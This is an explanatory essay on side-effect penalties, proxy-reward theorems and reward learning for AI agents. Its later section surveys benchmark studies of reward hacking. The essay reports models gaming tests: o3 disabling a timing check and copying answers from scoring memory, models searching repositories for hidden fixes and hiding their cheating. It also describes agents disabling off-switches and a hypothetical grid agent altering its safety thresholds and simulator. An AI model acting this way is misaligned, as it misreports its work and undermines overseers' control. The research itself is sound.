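The robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. Going straight takes two moves, breaks the vase and earns 8. Going around takes four moves and earns 6. Without a penalty for breaking the vase, the robot goes straight.

There are 11 possible states. While the vase is intact, the robot can be in any of the five other squares. Once it is broken, the robot can be in any of the six. At the start, the robot can reach all 11 states. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the six with a broken vase, so it has lost five and *d* = 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour loses none. (This assumes that the robot can keep moving after it reaches the goal.)

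If the robot is penalised once, when it breaks the vase, the direct route is worth 8 − β × 5/11, which is less than 6 when β is above 4.4. If the vase is replaced with an egg and the robot gets a reward of 10 for stepping on it, one move earns 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot will break the egg as long as β is below 19.8. Any β between 4.4 and 19.8 therefore gives the right behaviour in both cases. These limits depend on the length of the detour and the size of the task reward, not on how much the principal likes her vase.

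This range is wide, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights can be very small. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal *i*, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could earn on that goal if it took action *a* now and acted as well as possible afterwards. Then:

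- penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|
- scale(s) = the sum over all i of Qᵢ(s, do nothing)
- total reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Suppose the grid robot has two auxiliary goals, having flowers in the vase (worth 10) and standing in the top left corner (worth 4). If we ignore discounting, breaking the vase reduces the value of the first goal from 10 to 0 and leaves the second at 4. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 14, so the robot loses λ × 10/14. The detour is the better choice when λ is above 2.8.

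This works even if nobody knows the principal's true objective. Breaking an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including hers. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

Relative reachability in its basic form penalises only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Penalising gains can be useful, even though a principal rarely minds if an agent becomes more able to do what she wants. Suppose the agent expects someone to switch it off. If it disables the switch, it can achieve far more of its auxiliary goals than if it does nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

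### Change compared with what?

The hardest part of designing a penalty may be choosing the baseline. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that the obvious choice, the state the world was in when the agent started, will make the agent resist every change, including those caused by nature and other people.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while a robot runs an unrelated errand. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so a robot with a relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline takes the dish off the belt. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) found similar behaviour in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. Their robot was penalized for any difference from the initial state, including the position of a toy train,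 so it immediately broke the train to stop it from moving.

An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted, and the agent incurs a penalty when the world differs from it. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But a problem arises if the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the robot gets a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so after the rescue the robot incurs a penalty at every step while the vase survives. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

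Relative reachability penalises lost options, and with discounting it penalises even an intact vase. In the baseline, the vase is already broken, but from the rescued state the agent would need a few steps to break it, so states with a broken vase count as slightly harder to reach. Without discounting, that loss disappears, and so does the offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline, another proposal by Turner and colleagues, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot pays for the rescue once and has no reason to undo it. These are the results that Krakovna and colleagues report for discounted relative reachability, including a third test in which the robot has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner:

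| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rescue the vase and keep it safe | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid trapping the box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The box test comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). A robot with no penalty trapped the box, and so did a robot penalized by the simpler measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline. Both ways of moving the box are irreversible, so that measure gave the robot no reason to avoid trapping it.

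The stepwise baseline, however, can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent avoids a penalty. Designers therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after the drop, and penalize it for the future breakage as soon as it drops the vase.

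That still does not cover every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

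Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, while saving the vase on the belt was the purpose of the task, and a good penalty would have to distinguish the two. Krakovna and colleagues suggest returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is safe, so that it loses reward by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this might also outweigh other harms. Many tasks also have no clear finished state, and an agent that receives reward for as long as it is running has a reason to resist being switched off.

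In some jobs, doing nothing is dangerous. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. If the penalty measures impact against that crash, it gives the car no reason to avoid spilling coffee on the seats. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not as a standard of good performance. But a poor baseline still distorts the measurement. Lindner and colleagues regard finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

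### From small grids to larger ones

In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared several agent designs in five small grids. Attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline passed all five tests. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed two, putting a rescued vase back on a belt in one and disabling an off-switch in the other. An agent using attainable utility preservation also disabled the switch when the pen­alty was changed to count only losses. An agent with no penalty failed three tests.

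The successful agent had a perfect model of its grid and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model also disabled the switch, because the penalty for each step was too small.

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that an agent should preserve options because its principal may later want something else done in the same environment. Their agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent with no extra reward and an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start each caused an average of two side effects per episode, while the future-task agent caused none. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but an agent using an approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for the agent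 with no extra reward.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and its side-effect score depends on how much it disturbs green cells, which do not affect its reward. Agents trained only on the task reward did the tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

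Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with only one auxiliary goal. They obtained it by training a neural network to compress what the agent observed during random exploration into a single number. The table compares their agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but no penalty:

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
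|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Turner and colleagues also tested a crude penalty for any difference from the starting grid. It kept side effects low in the three tasks where little changed on its own. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, much like the robot that interfered with the sushi.

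These results are encouraging because one almost arbitrary goal prevented much of the damage. But the agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments. A heavy enough penalty also made the agent stop moving.

More recent work has changed parts of the design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes, the choice that led to the disabled off-switch in 2019. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and adjust the penalty's weight according to how often harm occurs.

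Researchers measure the unrequested changes that office assistants make, even though nobody can list every state such an agent might reach through email and a calendar. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore have each tool in their simulation declare which resources it reads and changes. The tool for updating a calendar event, for example, declares that it reads and writes that event. A program can then check that the agent looked at an event before changing it. The declarations don't show, however, whether the user wants the change.

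### Side effects worth having

This last problem affects impact penalties too. Suppose we penalize the disk agent by λ for every gigabyte it deletes. Deleting the logs then scores 40 − 40λ, and deleting the archive scores 90 − 90λ. If λ is below 1, the agent deletes the archive. If λ is above 1, it deletes nothing. No value of λ makes it do what the principal wants, which is to delete the logs and keep the archive.

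A better measure of change could help, but only if it rates the loss of the archive at more than 90/40 = 2.25 times the loss of the logs. Relative reachability might not rate it that high, because deleting old logs is just as irreversible as deleting the archive. Attainable utility preservation might work if enough of the auxiliary goals involve the records, but then the designer has to choose the right goals, which is part of the problem the penalty was meant to solve.

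Lindner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, the penalty would discourage it from doing so.

One approach is to have the agent ask a human overseer which features of the environment it may change. Lindner and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent chooses the most informative questions. Lindner and colleagues also suggest having the agent ask for feedback when the impact penalty is high.

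As with any approval rule, the result depends on what the agent asks. The disk agent that mistook the archive for duplicates might have asked permission to delete some duplicates, and its principal might well have agreed. An impact penalty has the same weakness, because an agent that expects to lose no records expects little penalty. The method also needs someone to describe the environment as a list of features, which Krakovna and colleagues note is more work for the designer.

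Another approach is for the robot to infer what people want from how they have left their surroundings. If a vase stands intact in a room that someone crosses every day, she has probably been walking around it. A 2019 method by Shah and colleagues estimates how likely a person acting on each possible reward function would have been to produce the state the robot finds. It then adds the reward function that best explains this state to the one she specified.

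Suppose a person who does not care about a vase has a 50 per cent chance of breaking it each day, and a person who does care never breaks it. The probability that the vase is still intact after five days is 1/32 if she does not care and 1 if she does. A robot that began with even odds and finds the vase intact should then put the probability that she cares about it at 32/33, or about 97 per cent.

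Unlike an impact penalty, this method can recognise changes that people want. In one test, a toy train needed batteries to keep running. One battery was gone and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that the person wanted it to run and put in the other battery. Both impact penalties in the comparison, including relative reachability, penalised the robot for using up a battery. Under these penalties, the robot used the battery only when the reward included the train and the penalty was small.

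An object's survival isn't evidence that people care about it if they had no opportunity to harm it. When Shah and colleagues placed a vase far from the person's route, the robot broke it. The penalties prevented the robot from doing so. The robot also left the vase alone when it did not know where the person had started, because it considered routes the person might have taken past the vase. The experiments assumed that the robot knew how its environment worked and had a list of relevant features.

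An archive that has survived on a crowded disk for years is probably there because somebody wants it. Its survival is much weaker evidence that anyone wants it if everyone who used the disk believed it couldn't be deleted.

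## How much harm can an incomplete utility function do?

The harm the disk agent could do to its principal was limited to the value of the archive. Other agents can keep trading away what their proxy omits for as long as they run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, the principal's loss from such an agent has no limit, even if the proxy omits only one of the many things she values.

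### Trading one attribute for another

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that the principal values. Her utility function is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states where C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. C is also continuous and increases with every attribute, so once resources are fully used, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy is a continuous function of only J of these attributes, where J < L, and it increases with each of them.

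The agent changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. Its proxy score approaches the highest feasible score, or grows without bound if there is no highest score. These are the model's only assumptions about how the agent works.

If the agent settles in some state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it a little would free some resources, which the agent could spend on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise its score, so it would not have settled in that state.

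This may be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad. Unlimited harm also requires that, for every utility level *u*, the feasible states worth at least *u* to the principal form a compact set, which here means a closed set that does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if the following is true. For every utility level *u*, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute, there is a number B such that, if the attribute's lowest possible value is below B, optimising the proxy brings the principal's utility down to *u* or less. (If the proxy score climbs unevenly, her utility may recover at times, but it keeps falling back.)

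The following argument shows why the condition is sufficient. For any *u*, the feasible states worth at least *u* form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. If the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough, the agent can lower that attribute from its level in this state and use the freed resources to raise an included one. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than every feasible state worth at least *u*. An agent whose proxy score keeps approaching the highest possible value must therefore eventually stay in states worth less than *u*.

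For example, suppose a principal values two attributes, the speed of her website and the reliability of its backups, and an agent divides the capacity of 16 servers between them. Each attribute scores 3 points with eight servers, gains a point whenever its capacity doubles and loses a point whenever its capacity halves. Her utility is the sum of the two scores, but the proxy includes only speed.

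| Servers for speed | Servers for backups | Speed score (proxy) | Backup score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1.00 | 3.81 | 4.81 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 14 | 2 | 3.81 | 1.00 | 4.81 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 | 0.00 | 3.91 |
| 15.75 | 0.25 | 3.98 | −2.00 | 1.98 |
| 15.999 | 0.001 | 4.00 | −9.97 | −5.97 |

The agent starts at the top of the table and works down. At first the principal benefits, because her website was slow and she had more backup capacity than she needed. After the even split, she loses more from reduced backups than she gains from each increase in speed. The speed score can never exceed 4, but the backup score can fall without limit. If something kept at least one server on backups, her utility would not fall below 3.91.

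The result would be different if the two attributes traded off at a constant rate, for example if the scores could take any values that add up to 10 or less. The agent could then raise speed without limit, losing one point of backups for each point of speed, and the principal's utility would stay at 10. The compactness condition fails here because the set of states with utility 10 is unbounded.

The harm comes from trade-offs that get worse as the agent continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with what they call sensitivity, the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. Speed starts with seven times the sensitivity of backups, but when 15 servers are on speed and one is on backups, backups have 15 times the sensitivity of speed.

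The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, utility eventually falls below its starting level.

The outcome in this example is milder than the theorem's, though. An agent that maximises revenue plus engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a utility of 14.1 out of a possible 20. It has no reason to push diversity or well-being below zero, because the constraint uses squares and negative values would use up resources instead of freeing them. A constraint like this meets the theorem's assumptions only while every attribute is positive.

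### Two ways to keep the gain

The principal can still benefit from an incomplete proxy if the agent leaves the omitted attributes exactly as they are. She can then use her own utility function as the proxy, with those attributes fixed at their current values, and any rise in the proxy raises her utility by the same amount. This restriction on the agent is an idealised version of the impact penalties discussed in the previous section. In the website example, the agent could use only idle servers, and could do nothing if there were none. If four were idle, it could increase the servers used for speed from two to six, raising the speed score from 1 to 2.58. In practice, the agent would also have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed.

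The principal can instead change the proxy as the world changes. This is not enough on its own, because an agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain as soon as it starts. In the worst case, her best option is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which gives up omitted attributes only as far as this improves the proxy. They prove that if the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, any small improvement in the proxy also raises the principal's utility. She can let the agent work for a while, look at the new state and choose the attributes again.

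For the website, she would start with speed and stop the agent when the servers are evenly split. If the agent moves one server a day and she checks once a week, she finds nine servers on speed and seven on backups, which is only slightly past the best split and gives a utility of 5.98. If it moves 13 servers between checks, she finds 15 on speed and one on backups, and she is worse off than when she started. The method works only if the agent is slow compared with the principal and doesn't interfere with her ability to change the proxy.

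She also has to see what is happening to the attributes she left out. Designers often leave an attribute out because it is hard to measure, as with community well-being in the recommender example, so they may not notice when the proxy needs to change.

Combining the two methods gives a stronger guarantee. At each step, the proxy includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent holds the other attributes fixed. This process converges to the best feasible state if utility is concave and the constraint is convex, which roughly means that each increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources than the last.

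### How much would a safe proxy have to contain?

A principal who cannot supervise the agent might try to write a proxy good enough to need no correction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information such a proxy would need.

In their model, the agent chooses a policy and the environment produces an outcome, which can be a long history such as years of computer logs. The true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the designer wants it. The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which also depends only on the outcome. They call such objectives consequentialist, because how the agent brought about the outcome makes no difference.

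Mutual information measures, in bits, how much information the proxy contains about the true reward. A proxy built from a 1,000-bit message about what the designer wants can contain at most 1,000 bits of information about the true reward. This limit holds whether the message is reward code, examples of human choices or a list of principles.

Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's performance with two baselines:

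- The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They give the example of a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there.
- The primordial value is the best expected true reward from optimising a reward function that someone chose without any such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

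They are interested in cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which can be set anywhere from the primordial value plus half its standard deviation up to the contemporary value. With the highest threshold, a "catastrophe" may just mean doing worse than an untrained agent would.

The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The contemporary value is what the utility company gets from running the grid as it does now. An agent that does nothing preserves this value, and one that acts at random would probably cause minor disruptions at most, since even writing a change that the company would accept takes some skill.

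Now suppose a very capable agent is scored by a proxy based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer could forbid both tricks once she knew about them, but could not list every such trick in advance.

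The theorem gives a minimum for the information in any proxy that keeps performance at or above the threshold *t*:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

Here *q* is the lowest threshold allowed, as defined above. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments that might be the real one. The highest attainability of any outcome is *p*. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good.

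The part in brackets is roughly the number of bits needed to point to a good outcome. But that outcome may be out of reach, so the designer has to supply about 1/*p* alternatives. If *t* is 0.5, *q* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.001, the bracket comes to about 2.3 bits and the minimum to about 2,300 bits, which is less than 300 bytes and easy for anyone to supply.

Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are far larger. For the grid agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of them. If they are right, no designer could supply enough information, and a sufficiently capable agent would fall below the threshold whatever proxy the designer gave it.

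The estimate in terabytes is the weakest part of this argument. The number of bits needed to specify a good outcome depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long each one is. If one outcome in a thousand were good, about ten bits would be enough, even if recording each outcome took a warehouse of disks. To need a terabyte, good outcomes would have to be as rare as eight trillion heads in a row. Good outcomes might be that rare, since almost every possible sequence of log entries is gibberish. But a short rule can exclude gibberish, and the theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other.

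Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The result then depends on how attainable the groups are. They argue that grouping outcomes does not make the problem much easier, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyse, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is.

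That seems wrong for broad groups. Nobody could reproduce a particular year of grid logs entry by entry, but a capable agent could almost always bring about some year in which the grid ran normally. The attainability of that group is close to 1, so the designer hardly needs alternatives. She still has to define "ran normally" in a way the agent can't exploit, and passing the simulator's tests must have seemed like a good definition at first.

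### Why a less capable agent can do better

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law, that a poor proxy can be useful to an agent of limited capability. The agent balances its proxy reward against staying close to a baseline, which is a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The optimisation pressure, λ, sets the proxy's weight.

For example, an agent might have 1,000 ways of maintaining the grid software that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the grid. 500 of them have a true reward of 0.5, 499 have a true reward of 0.7, and the last, which disables the protective shutdowns, has a true reward of −1. The proxy scores these three groups 0, 1 and 2, so it puts the worst option first but ranks the other 999 correctly. Under the theorem's formula, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to λ times its proxy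 score.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of disabling the shutdowns | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 98% | −0.96 |

A little optimization pressure mostly moves the agent from mediocre options to good ones, because there are hundreds of good options and only one disastrous one, but a lot of pressure leads it to the disastrous one. In the website example, utility also rose before it fell.

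The theorem states that even a tiny amount of information about the true reward can produce a gain over the contemporary value, for some proxy and some λ. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem does not help the designer find the right λ, and in this example the difference between 2 and 5 is more than half the reward. Developers do something similar when they use reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn higher scores but keep it close to its original version or stop the training early. Both methods limit how useful the model can become.

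### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

There is a good case that they do not, because a language model is some way from an agent that optimises one fixed objective almost perfectly. It first learns to imitate human text, and is scored on its outputs rather than their consequences. Reinforcement learning then pushes it towards higher scores, but usually within the limits just mentioned. Its developers freeze it before deployment, so after that it is no longer trained to maximise anything. If they discover a loophole, they can change the reward before they train the next version.

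The result about unlimited harm is also fragile because it requires the proxy to put no weight at all on something. Suppose the website's proxy were speed plus a tenth of the backup score. The agent would stop with about 1.5 servers on backups and a utility of 4.40. The principal would be slightly worse off than at the start, but the damage would go no further. Proxies learned from human choices may put some weight on many things that no one would think to list.

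The theorem describes where the agent ends up but not how long it takes to get there. Someone who uses an agent for an afternoon may see only the period when utility is still rising.

The assumption that random behaviour is harmless holds for the grid agent only because the company reviews its changes. An agent with permission to delete files can do damage by accident. In jobs such as driving, where even doing nothing is dangerous, the contemporary value is already low. The argument that competence is the danger is much weaker in these jobs, because an incompetent agent is dangerous too.

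Freezing a model may offer less protection than it seems to. Marklund and colleagues note a worry that frozen systems might still behave as if they were optimising an outcome-based objective, and they leave open the question of when such systems are safe. Developers can fix loopholes between versions, but only the ones they notice. The harm therefore depends largely on how strongly deployed models pursue a score when it conflicts with what their users want.

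### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking is the best-studied form of this conflict. Early cases came from games and simulations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race, and a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a human judge would think the claw had grabbed it.

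Those systems had no representation of what their designers wanted. Newer ones often do, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program disabled part of the timing mechanism, then found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user intended this, and it answered "no" each time.

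On METR's general suite of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which puts it at about 30 per cent or higher. On one of those tasks, o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could read the whole scoring function, and possibly because the tasks were harder.

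Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. In 20 runs of one task, it planned a hack 80 per cent of the time. The rate was also 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat", 70 per cent with "Please do not reward hack" and 95 per cent when METR asked it to use the methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. Human testers could earn money for high scores on METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

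Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as searching a large log file for particular records. Each task had an honest solution and some shortcuts. In one run, o3 found and copied precomputed answers from a file that the task had not mentioned. The models took shortcuts at rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

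Thaman then made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. The typical honest solution now took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates also jumped in chains of five tasks, the shortest in which the agent had to produce something it could not check itself.

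Thaman closed the loopholes by hiding the answer files, protecting the scoring code and verifying each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no loss of successful runs. These changes in effect repair the proxy, and Thaman expects such fixes to help less as models find subtler exploits.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) removed the answers altogether and gave coding models problems chosen to be difficult. Nearly every model still searched for a solution to copy, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They rarely did this on easier problems. Some of what Gui counts as cheating could be innocent, such as listing the installed software libraries, but searching the repository's raw storage for a deleted fix is harder to explain as innocent.

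Some figures from 2026 are much higher. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of METR's MirrorCode test. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a public coding benchmark, and the auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from finding a known fix. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* gives METR's figure of 16 per cent for successful runs on its hardest tasks.

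| Source | Models | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 | Hacks among all runs, general software tasks | 0.7% |
| Thaman | 13 models | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | 0–13.9% |
| Thaman | The same 13 | Runs with an exploit, hard tasks | 1.2–22.3% |
| Secure AI Now | Models METR tested | Cheating among successful runs, hardest tasks | 16% |
| Rogero | Claude Opus 4.8 | Retrieved fixes among successful solutions | 63% |
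| Rogero | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts to hack, early MirrorCode tasks | About 80% |

Averaging these figures or reading the table as a trend would be a mistake, because some figures count attempts and others only successes, and the tasks differ in how easy they are to exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling such rates for the same reasons. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

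Cheating rates are high enough to spoil measurements of what models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

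### Does capability make it worse?

Both theorems predict more harm from a more capable optimiser, but the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Rogero cites Cursor's finding that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark found the same pattern, except for Claude models, and a third found that more capable models hack less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no clear trend. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat on some of the institute's cybersecurity tests.

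Training seems to matter more. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, at 88.5 and 87.9 per cent, but o3 exploited loopholes in 11.8 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained from the same base model. V3, whose further training was mainly on worked examples, exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of runs, compared with 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning instead. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

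This is consistent with METR's explanation. A model gets no reward for a high score on METR's tests, so if it cheats there, it probably learned to during training, when cheating increased its reward. Gui similarly calls the behaviour a learned shortcut, not a sign of intelligence.

Comparing different models is a poor test of the theorems, which describe what happens as a single proxy is optimised further. *Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It follows small open models through reinforcement learning and measures both their training score and whether they really solved the problem. In the models that learned to cheat, real performance levelled off or dropped at about the time the cheating began. This shows that the gain from optimising the proxy came to an end, though the loss was nowhere near unlimited.

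Each hack may also do more harm, even if the rate of hacking does not rise. METR described the hacks it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, because the code usually failed in ways that were easy to notice and the models were open about their methods. A user who gets a worthless program has lost some time but is otherwise about where she would have been without the agent. A year later, AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. It warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage.

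## What goes wrong when an agent infers utility from human behaviour?

An agent that learns its proxy from people's choices can pick up preferences that nobody thought to list. But to infer utility from choices, it needs a theory of how people choose, and errors in that theory end up in the proxy.

Researchers call this approach reward learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person carry out a task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI assistants, people say which of two outputs they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and train the assistant to score well on it.

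### From choices to rewards

The usual theory is that people are noisily rational. They tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, most often when the options are close. If G(A) and G(B) are the total rewards of two courses of events, then:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (G(A) − G(B))))

The number β measures how reliable the person is. When β is zero, she is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the better one. For pairs of options, this is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes in its account of RLHF.

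Suppose an agent initially thinks the archived records are equally likely to be worth 0 or 200 to the owner of the full disk. It then sees her delete her logs (plan A) rather than her archive (plan B). Plan A is worth 40 either way, while plan B is worth 90 if the records are worthless and −110 if they are worth 200. With β at 0.02, she would choose plan A with probability 1/(1 + e¹), or 27 per cent, if the records are worthless, and 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95 per cent, if they are worth 200. The agent should therefore raise its probability that the records are valuable from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or 78 per cent. A second choice of the same kind would raise it to 93 per cent.

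If β had been 0.2, a single choice would have made the agent practically certain. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on β, which the agent has to assume or estimate.

Developers of large systems adjust a neural network until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible, rather than comparing two hypotheses like this. If people prefer one answer to another 73 per cent of the time, for example, the fitted rewards for the two answers differ by 1/β.

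The method works if its assumptions hold. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof that an agent can work out the total reward of every course of events from the probability that a person chooses it over each of the others. The totals may all be off by the same constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. But the proof assumes that people are noisily rational, that they judge only the rewards in the events they compare, and that they see everything that happens.

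### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want for what they lead to.

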